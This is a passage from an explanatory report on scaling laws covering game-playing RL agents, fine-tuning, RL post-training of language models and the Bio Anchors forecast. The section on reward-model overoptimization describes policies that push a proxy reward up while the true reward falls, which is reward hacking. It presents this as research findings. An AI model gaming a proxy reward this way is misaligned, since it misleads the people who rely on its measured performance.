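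Jones also varied the difficulty of the game by using boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, or by about 120,000 over the whole range. The slope stayed the same, which *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also emphasises. Curves fitted to small boards predicted results on larger ones. As with the horizon in the MNIST task, a harder problem mainly shifted the curve. But Hex has very simple rules and a known best result, and Jones says the smoothness of the curves could be peculiar to it.

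Agents could also make up for less training by searching further during play. On the 9 by 9 board, an agent trained with ten times the compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to play equally well. A rule based only on training compute leaves out this trade-off.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) measures how the best network size grows with compute for AlphaZero agents playing Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, playing strength, measured by the odds of winning, grew with network size N as N^0.88 when training was long enough not to limit it. For the best networks at each compute budget C, strength grew as C^0.55. Setting the two equal gives N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88), an exponent of about 0.62. The exponent for Pentago was 0.63, although Pentago offers up to 288 moves per turn compared with 7 in Connect Four.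 Neumann and Gros deliberately did little tuning, so these exponents may have the same weakness as the earlier ones.

The networks' loss on positions solved by a computer poorly predicted how their playing strength would scale. Using a rule that minimises this loss could therefore lead to choosing the wrong network for winning games.

### A test at 100 times the compute

The earlier work on single agents involved limited tuning and lacked a measure that could predict performance. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind addressed both weaknesses in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which covers StarPilot and the survival and exploration game Craftax.

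To obtain Elo ratings in a single-player game, they had all agents play the same 1,024 held-out levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won that level, and equal returns counted as a draw. They calculated ratings from the win rates, with the rating of a randomly acting agent set to zero.

Researchers first tuned the learning rate and batch size, trying 49 combinations on four model sizes at each of several compute levels, and fitted power laws to the best settings. They then trained models of many sizes with equal compute, using ten runs per size, and fitted a parabola to find the best size. They measured size by compute per frame, the number of operations spent on each observation during training. As total training compute C increased, the best compute per frame grew as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, so the number of frames should grow slightly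 faster than the model.

| Study | Task | Exponent for model size | Growth in data with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues | Procgen games | 0.40 to 0.65 | 11 to 63 times |
| Hilton and colleagues | MNIST | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4 to 10 times |
| Hilton and colleagues | Dota 2 | 0.76 | 5 times |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | 0.62, 0.63 | about 13 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | StarPilot, Craftax | 0.44, 0.43 | about 50 times |

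For StarPilot alone, Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.65 on the easy setting and 0.54 on the hard one when they varied width. The better-tuned study's lower exponent fits the history of language models, where corrections to tuning and counting also lowered the exponent. But the two studies used different algorithms, so tuning may not fully explain the difference.

Zheng and colleagues fitted these rules to budgets of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested them at 10¹⁸. The predicted compute per frame was 31% too high in StarPilot and 3% too high in Craftax, and models of the predicted size scored 8 and 25 Elo points below the best, respectively. A 3% error should not lower the score more than a 31% error, so chance differences between runs probably account for much of these gaps. Choosing a slightly wrong size seems to reduce performance only a little, as it does for language models.

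Elo rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Elo predictions were off by 41 and 45 points, one too high and the other too low. Average return was much harder to predict than Elo. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit the returns even at the smaller budgets.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, 100 times the largest budget used for the fit, the predicted Elo was about 80 points too high in both games. Based on the fitted slopes, the agents played as well as predicted for slightly less than half their actual compute. Zheng and colleagues trained only the recommended model size at this budget, so we can't tell from this test whether another size would have done better. The shortfall could come from the wrong size, the wrong settings or a curve that was starting to flatten. The Craftax agent still scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous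 published best of 20.6%. It trained on 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent had used 4 billion.

Predicting an agent's Elo isn't enough to predict its score, because Elo depends on which agent wins each match and not on the margin. An agent that earns one point more than its rival on every level wins every match, as does one that earns a hundred more. Predicting the reward would still require finding out how Elo translates into reward at the new scale.

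### When the smaller model pulls ahead

Zheng and colleagues compared two model sizes in Craftax and found that the best size did not always grow with compute. The larger model did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again at 10¹⁵, so they left the lowest compute budget out of their fit.

The researchers suggest that the design of the game is responsible. Agents first learned to fight enemies, which earns rewards. They later learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more, and stopped fighting because the first level doesn't require it. An agent that swaps one skill for another can reuse its parameters instead of needing more. At equal compute, the smaller model also sees more frames, which gives it an advantage during the swap. The success rates for the two skills changed as this explanation predicts, but the researchers did not test it by changing the rules of the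 game.

Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They argue that we shouldn't expect a scaling law in every environment, because the pattern depends on how the rewards, the game and the learning algorithm interact. This reversal in one game shows that a rule can predict well over several orders of magnitude and still be wrong within part of that range, although it doesn't show how common such cases are. A developer who had stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP might have concluded that larger models were worse.

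### Reusing experience

Value-based methods train a network to estimate the future reward from each possible action. They can learn from stored experience, so a developer can choose how many updates the network makes for each new step in the environment. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) kept model size fixed and found that more updates per step, which take more compute, reduced the new data needed to reach a given return. The data requirement fell as a power law towards a minimum.

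Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added model size. For a given return, the data needed followed

D = D_min + (a/u)^α + (b/N)^β

where u is the number of updates per step and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. Larger models and more updates both save data, but neither can reduce the requirement below D_min. Because compute is proportional to u × N × D, a developer has to divide it three ways.

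Model size also affects the quality of the targets a value-based network learns from. In next-token training, the text supplies the right answer whatever the model's size. A value-based network's target combines the latest reward with an estimate of later rewards, and a recent copy of the network itself produces that estimate. Fu and colleagues found that small networks produced poor targets, and that larger batches made these networks fit the targets more closely, which raised their error on unseen data. A separate network trained on a small network's targets also did badly, even if it was much larger. Large networks gained from larger batches, so a batch size tuned on a small model can make a large one look worse than it is.

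On four simulated robot tasks, the formula's average error was 10% for the combinations of model size and number of updates used to fit it, and 18% for combinations outside that range. At equal compute, increasing only the number of updates required 26% more data than the recommended split, and increasing only model size required 11% more. Many other combinations did about as well as the recommended split. The fitted exponents varied between tasks, and like Hilton and colleagues, the team could not extrapolate return directly. They used a combined budget of compute and data instead, so their rule predicts how to divide a larger budget but not how well the robot will perform.

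## Do the rules survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of language models?

After pre-training a language model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and then apply reinforcement learning. Each of these post-training stages has its own objective, so the split between parameters and training tokens that minimizes pre-training loss may not produce the best final model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) argues that post-training makes standard scaling laws less directly useful for decisions about deployed models.

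### Pricing pre-training in task data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much task data pre-training can replace. They trained models to predict Python code, some from scratch and others after pre-training on ordinary text. For each pre-trained model, they estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. This is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed

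D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N leaves out the embedding. The exponents α and β are not those of the loss formula. For pre-training on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. The measured curves give a multiplier closer to 1,000, so the fit is approximate. Ten times as much Python would cut the multiplier by a factor of 6.6, because pre-training matters less when there is more task data.

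Since β is about twice α, increasing the parameters tenfold adds as much effective data as increasing the Python data roughly 100-fold. Larger models have more capacity and also carry over more from pre-training. With a small, fixed amount of Python data, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained ones kept improving.

The rate depends on the pre-training text. When half of that text was code in languages other than Python, β stayed at 0.38 but α fell to 0.096. Using ten times the parameters then had the same effect as using about 9,000 times as much Python data. This rate can't be applied literally, because a dataset 9,000 times larger would no longer count as scarce.

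Pre-training could do harm when Python data was plentiful. Models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch on more than about 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and suggested that better tuning might prevent it. They had used settings chosen for training on text from scratch, including the long warmup that had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' small runs. On small datasets, training ended before the warmup did, so the constants may be unreliable too.

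The formula also leaves out how long pre-training lasted. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the number of pre-training steps as a variable. A developer can extend its curve to unlimited pre-training to estimate the most that pre-training could contribute to a task, and use that estimate to help choose between more pre-training and more task data.

### When longer pre-training backfires

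Such an estimate assumes that further pre-training never makes the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where it does. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pre-training were always better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. It was no better than a copy pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

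In models with about 1 billion parameters, the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. At first, the gains from pre-training outweighed this added damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the gains. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern, and the turning point came earlier when the parameters changed more.

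This can happen in a simplified network that learns patterns in the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise in the parameters then adds at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one raises the noisy network's loss.

A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it also limits how much the model can learn from the new task. Even with the learning rate tuned for each task, long pre-training eventually worsened results on two of six tasks in the 30-million-parameter models. Long pre-training also raised the loss on general web text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks. The evidence from OLMo-1B is harder to interpret because its checkpoints came from a single run, so the learning rate had decayed by a different amount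 at each one.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found the opposite in a 1-billion-parameter model that they pre-trained mostly on mathematical text. Versions with more pre-training did better after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they had seen only 10 to 200 tokens per parameter, so the two results are compatible. The risk is greatest for small, heavily over-trained models. Llama 3 8B, at 1,875 tokens per parameter, is not far below the point where OLMo-1B declined, though that point probably differs between models. Calculations based only on pre-training loss could therefore overstate the value of training a small model for longer.

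### A reward curve with a ceiling

Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pre-trained network, unlike the game-playing agents, which learned from scratch. In a typical setup, the model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that reached correct answers more likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the results improve with compute. They fitted

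R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the ceiling, the share it would solve with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The team treats B and C_mid as measures of efficiency, since they affect how quickly a model approaches its ceiling.

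Suppose a model starts at 40%, its ceiling is 60% and C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 50% after 1,000 hours whatever the value of B. After 10,000 hours, it reaches 58.2% if B is 1 and 59.8% if B is 2. A steeper curve starts more slowly, though. After 100 hours, the model is at 41.8% if B is 1 and 40.2% if B is 2.

Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the effects of some of the changes that the team tested.

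| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the output layer | raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for updating the model (CISPO, GSPO) | raised the ceiling substantially |
| Longer solutions, up to 32,000 tokens | raised the ceiling but slowed early progress |
| Larger batches | raised the ceiling but slowed early progress |
| Generating solutions without pausing for each update | raised efficiency, with a similar ceiling |
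| More solutions per problem, with the same total batch | little change |

The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most runs now had about the same estimated ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Going back to the older update formula, for example, lowered the efficiency parameter B from 2.01 to 1.77. Whether a choice raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. Estimated ceilings also varied by about 0.02 between identical runs, so differences of that size mean little.

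A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the result at 100,000. Such a prediction is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but it extends the curve only twofold. Gadre and colleagues, by comparison, predicted the result of a pre-training run that used 300 times the compute of the runs they fitted.

### Larger models and the number of updates

The ScaleRL curve describes one model and one set of problems, so it contains neither N nor D. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws that include model size to future work. In their one large comparison, Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train the two models.

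Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied size systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems and measured L, the share of test problems that a model failed. For each size, they fitted

log L = E(N) − k(N) log C, with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

where E(N) sets the level of the line and k(N) its slope. If k is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts failures by about a fifth. Larger models had steeper slopes, but the gain shrank with size, especially beyond 32 billion parameters. When N equals the fitted constant N₀, the slope is half its maximum, K_max.

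In Tan and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, larger models did better at equal compute up to 32 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model at first outperformed the 72-billion one. The 72-billion model uses 2.25 times as much compute per token, so the same amount of compute allows fewer than half as many training steps. This resembles the pre-training trade-off, but it does not give a compute-optimal size for the whole training process, because the experiments started from existing models and counted only the compute for reinforcement learning.

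Fits to Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model well. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models, but with different constants. Llama 3 70B solved at most about 50% of the test problems, compared with about 59% for Qwen2.5 72B. Model size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will do after reinforcement learning.

The formula also has no ceiling, so with enough compute the failure rate would approach zero. The fitted ceiling of 0.61 for ScaleRL with the 8-billion-parameter model means 39% of the problems would remain unsolved. A straight line and a curve that levels off can look alike over a short range but give very different long-range forecasts.

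Repeating data was far less harmful than in pre-training. With the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times made no clear difference, but the models overfitted at 100. This is probably partly because a model writes new solutions each time it sees a problem, so it does not train on identical text. Training on mathematics improved results on other maths tests, but it barely helped with code or science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

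*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning among writing solutions, scoring them and updating the model. With simple scoring rules, the best runs of a 3-billion-parameter model usually used about 72% of the budget for updates. When a second model scored each step of a solution, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because the scoring itself used compute.

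The best split also depended on whether the model was judged by its training reward, its final answers or the quality of its reasoning. These results are tentative because the study used small models and few repeat runs. The best final-answer scores under different rewards also ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4%, while the standard error with 500 test questions is about 2 points.

### Dividing compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning

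Most of these studies measure what reinforcement learning adds to a finished model. Shen and colleagues varied both pre-training and reinforcement learning, using chess to keep the experiments affordable. They pre-trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of a solution right.

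The joint analysis covers 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters. The share of puzzles solved on the first attempt followed

R = f(L_pre) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

where L_pre is the pre-training loss, C_RL is the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref is a reference amount. The function f gives performance at that reference amount, which was higher for models with a lower pre-training loss. The function g gives the gain from ten times as much reinforcement learning. It rose with the number of pre-training tokens and, more weakly, with model size. Two models with the same pre-training loss can therefore improve at different rates.

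Shen and colleagues combined this formula with a Chinchilla-style law fitted to their chess data and searched for the best use of each total compute budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28% when it was 680 million. In this setting, the usual compute-optimal rule still worked for dividing the pre-training budget between model size and data, with no systematic departure, but it could not determine how large that budget should be.

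The answer changes if a model gets several attempts. Reinforcement learning steadily improved the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. More pre-training was often a better use of compute for raising that chance. An analysis of individual moves suggests why. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

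The formula applies only while performance is still rising, because it uses a straight line to approximate the middle of a curve that levels off. The maths experiment showed the same links between pre-training loss, pre-training tokens and later gains. But it used only one model size, so it does not show how to trade parameters against tokens outside chess.

### When the measured reward stops tracking the intended one

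A program can check a maths answer, but not whether an explanation is helpful. For tasks like writing explanations, developers often collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. This is the clearest case in which a better score on the training objective can mean worse performance, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

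Measuring the effect with people would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

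They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the original with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Best-of-n means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constant α reflects the initial gain and β the growing harm, and both differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward changes as follows.

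| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score gets no warning. The best stopping point, where the slope is zero, is d = α / (2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain disappears entirely at twice that distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then held in a test with n up to 60,000.

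Simple noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward would rise by half a point on average for each extra proxy point. It would never fall, so the real proxies must have had other flaws.

Enlarging the language model did not prevent over-optimization. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons did help, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whether that loss came from more parameters or more data. An equal-loss exchange rate may therefore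 apply to the reward model, although applying one to the language model does little to prevent over-optimization.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

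Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approached this by modelling the task as choosing among answers whose true rewards vary normally with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 24%. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that, more optimization cannot raise the limit and may exploit errors in the proxy.

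They tested the predicted scaling with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted scaling explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. But the limit only levels off, whereas the gold reward in the earlier experiments fell. A developer therefore cannot use the limit to predict where a particular proxy will start to do harm. Neither study used human judges to measure that point.

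## How did the Bio Anchors forecast turn parameters into training compute?

Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, better known as Bio Anchors, made the most detailed use of an exchange rate in an AI forecast. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra first estimated the size of such a model by comparing it with the human brain, then used a scaling law to convert that size into training data and compute. Finally, she projected when cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make the training affordable. She used the scaling laws available in mid-2020, before Hoffmann and colleagues revised them.

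### From a brain to a training run

The report contains six ways of estimating the compute requirement, each anchored to something in biology. Three of them, which together carry 65% of the weight according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treat the model as a scaled-up version of the neural networks of 2020. They use the formula

training compute = F × H × K P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person would in one second. A language model processes three or four words of text in a subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that count as one data point. It is short if the model gets useful feedback on every word, and long if the model has to act for months before anyone can tell how well it did. P is the number of parameters, and K P^α is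 the number of data points that a model of that size needs. Multiplying H by K P^α gives the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the training compute in FLOP.

The formula has no separate term for the backward pass. This omits a factor of three, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She set F ten times higher, at 10¹⁶, to allow for the limits of 2020 architectures. To convert F into a parameter count, she assumed that a network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, and that it runs 0.1 to 10 times per second, roughly in line with human speech and reaction times. Each parameter then accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 operations per second, so the model could have from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value was about 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion, which is slightly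 below her figure for the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

### An exponent of 0.8

Cotra based the exponent α on theory and the few measurements available. Much of learning theory suggests that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. Kaplan and colleagues had published exponents of 0.37 and 0.74, and Hestness and colleagues had published one of about 1.4, though these come from rules that answer different questions. Cotra gave more weight to the results from Kaplan and colleagues and chose a median of 0.8, with a wide spread.

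In one reader's replica of the model, the exponent α has a standard deviation of 0.2. The replica sets the level of the curve at 1 trillion parameters, where the median is about 160 billion data points and the standard deviation is one and a half orders of magnitude. In an extrapolation from 1 trillion to 300 trillion parameters, one standard deviation in α changes the amount of data by a factor of 3, while one standard deviation in the level changes it by a factor of 32. The coefficient K therefore contributes far more uncertainty than the exponent, although the exponent later got most of the attention.

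### Seconds, hours or years per data point

The horizon is even more uncertain. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and divided that range among three versions of the forecast.

| Version | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
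| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

The report gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but a median of one year fits a lower end of about 12 days.

The medium version's 8.8 hours is about 32,000 seconds. With 100 trillion data points, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The same number of data points reproduces the other two medians to within a factor of about three. The medians imply only about a third of a data point per parameter, though each data point in the medium version is more than a working day of experience.

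Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how inefficiently neural networks learn. GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text, and OpenAI's Dota 2 system played for about 7,000 subjective years. She argued that a model able to transform the economy on its own would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person. Training would then have to produce a good learner, a process researchers call meta-learning. Evolution may have selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years, because it can take that long to tell which of two similar animals learns better. If the same is true of neural networks, one data point could take a year.

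As an illustration, she estimated what it would take to train a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, about 3 billion parameters and a K of 1,700:

3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 2020 prices, this would have cost about $200 million. (The printed formula has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but only 3 billion gives the stated result.)

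A fourth anchor also uses the exchange rate but replaces the 300 trillion parameters with 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Each data point in this version lasts multiple years, according to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. The median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, lower than the medium version's, because the much smaller model needs far fewer data points. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network.

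### Correcting for Chinchilla

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in proportion to parameters. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* drew attention to the result and suggested that it had implications for Bio Anchors. Jacob Hilton, who later led the study of single-agent reinforcement learning, replied by working out the first implication. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, it needs 10,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.8, and 100,000 times as much with an exponent of 1. Since the model is the same size in both cases, the higher exponent also requires ten times as much compute. He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone who relied on the neural network anchors.

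The factor of ten depends on the starting point. The 300-trillion-parameter model is only 1,700 times larger than GPT-3, which gives a factor of 1,700^0.2, or about 4.4. Hilton's calculation also assumes that the old and new rules give the same amount of data for current models. They do not, so a full correction has to change K as well as α.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 21.2 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters. At the same ratio, a model with 300 trillion parameters would need about 6,400 trillion tokens. How much this adds to the original forecast depends on which value of K counts as the original.

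| Basis for K, with α = 0.8 | Data points for 300 trillion parameters | Increase after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The replica's median | 15 trillion | about 420 times |
| Cotra's printed compute medians | about 100 trillion | about 64 times |
| The video game example | 650 trillion | about 10 times |

The reader who built the replica reported an increase of about two and a half orders of magnitude, close to the figure in the top row. Nearly all of that increase comes from the coefficient, because changing the exponent contributes only a factor of three between 1 trillion and 300 trillion parameters.

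All these corrections treat one token as one data point, which is awkward when H is measured in seconds, because a subjective second of reading contains several tokens. Applying the 20-token rule directly, without a horizon, gives 6 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × (6 × 10¹⁵), or about 10³¹ FLOP, which equals the original median for the short-horizon version. The corrected formula gives about 2 × 10³³ FLOP for the same version, mainly because it multiplies every data point by a horizon of 32 seconds. Someone who thinks ordinary next-token training would be enough therefore has little reason to raise the original short-horizon estimate.

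### Why did better training lengthen the forecast?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to Hilton's conclusion. He expected the new rule to bring transformative AI closer, because it lets developers reach a given level of performance with less compute than the old one. nostalgebraist replied that the rule should shorten the real wait, unless data ran short, but that it lengthens the wait in Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors bases its parameter count on the brain and keeps it fixed, so its forecast always depends on when a "sufficiently expensive model" arrives, however good smaller models become in the meantime.

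For Gopher, the discovery roughly halves the compute estimate if a forecaster holds the loss fixed, but multiplies it by 19 if the forecaster holds the model's size fixed and assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

To fix the forecast, Kokotajlo suggested lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. Hilton answered that this depends on whether the discovery amounted to several years of progress beyond what forecasters already expected. He thought it fell far short of that, so he expected it to shorten timelines much less. nostalgebraist added that the original distribution for α was broad and already gave substantial weight to exponents of 1 or more, which makes the news less important for the forecast.

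Whether the parameter count should stay fixed depends on what can be inferred from the brain's size about its performance. A brain need not have the compute-optimal balance of size and experience, because evolution worked under different constraints from a developer. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a shorter calculation based partly on Cotra's, explicitly treats the brain as a network trained until its loss stops falling. It reasons that extra neurons use an animal's energy and add weight, while a long evolution places no burden on the animal. Under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a compute-optimal network has to be 2 to 2.25 times larger than a fully trained one to reach the same loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, the factor is about seven. On this assumption, the transformative model would need more parameters than the brain's size suggests, which works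 against Kokotajlo's repair.

### Can developers avoid long horizons?

Cotra gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter than a task's natural length. People can reward actions they expect to help later, as adults do when they praise a child for finishing homework. A developer can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain many of them together. Some skills, such as arithmetic, may carry over from short problems to longer ones. Long-range behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. She put a typical Dota 2 game at about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played well with a horizon of about two minutes because its quick reactions made up for weaker strategy. She expected such methods to work better in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and acknowledged that a more accurate model would shift weight towards short horizons over time.

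Training usually mixes horizons, so H has to be an average. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last one second, the average is about 315,000 seconds, or 3.7 days. For the average to fall to 32 seconds, only about one data point in a million could last a year. Developers can therefore avoid the extra compute for long horizons only if the model needs extremely few long examples.

Cotra also tried a version in which each timescale is ten times longer than the last, from one second to 32 years. A share q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, with whatever is left going to the longest. The average timescale is 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and 15 minutes when q is 0.8. Even when q is 0.8, the 32-year examples account for more than half the average, although they make up only one data point in two million. No experiment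 had established which value of q was realistic.

A researcher at Epoch concluded in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that the multiplier was too hard to estimate for precise forecasts. One way to estimate it is to fit scaling laws for the task, but this takes many well-tuned runs, and even the experienced team that published the first scaling laws for language models got an exponent wrong. The other way, reasoning from how long feedback takes, probably gives too high an answer, because someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback within hours or days rather than years. There is no accepted way to divide such a task into shorter ones and weigh them.

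The researcher's other objection is that developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Language models are already trained roughly this way. Pre-training has a horizon of one token, and the later training from human feedback has a longer horizon but uses far less data. Applying the formula to the full length of the final task would then overestimate the compute. The researcher suggested estimating the compute for each phase separately, using that phase's horizon, but had not tested this.

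These objections leave the basic idea partly intact. Theory predicts that longer horizons need proportionally more samples when a model learns a task directly, and the laboratory test on labelled digits found the same apart from a constant term. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* still gave better than even odds that data should grow in proportion to parameters, and it advised keeping a broad distribution like Cotra's while leaning towards short horizons.

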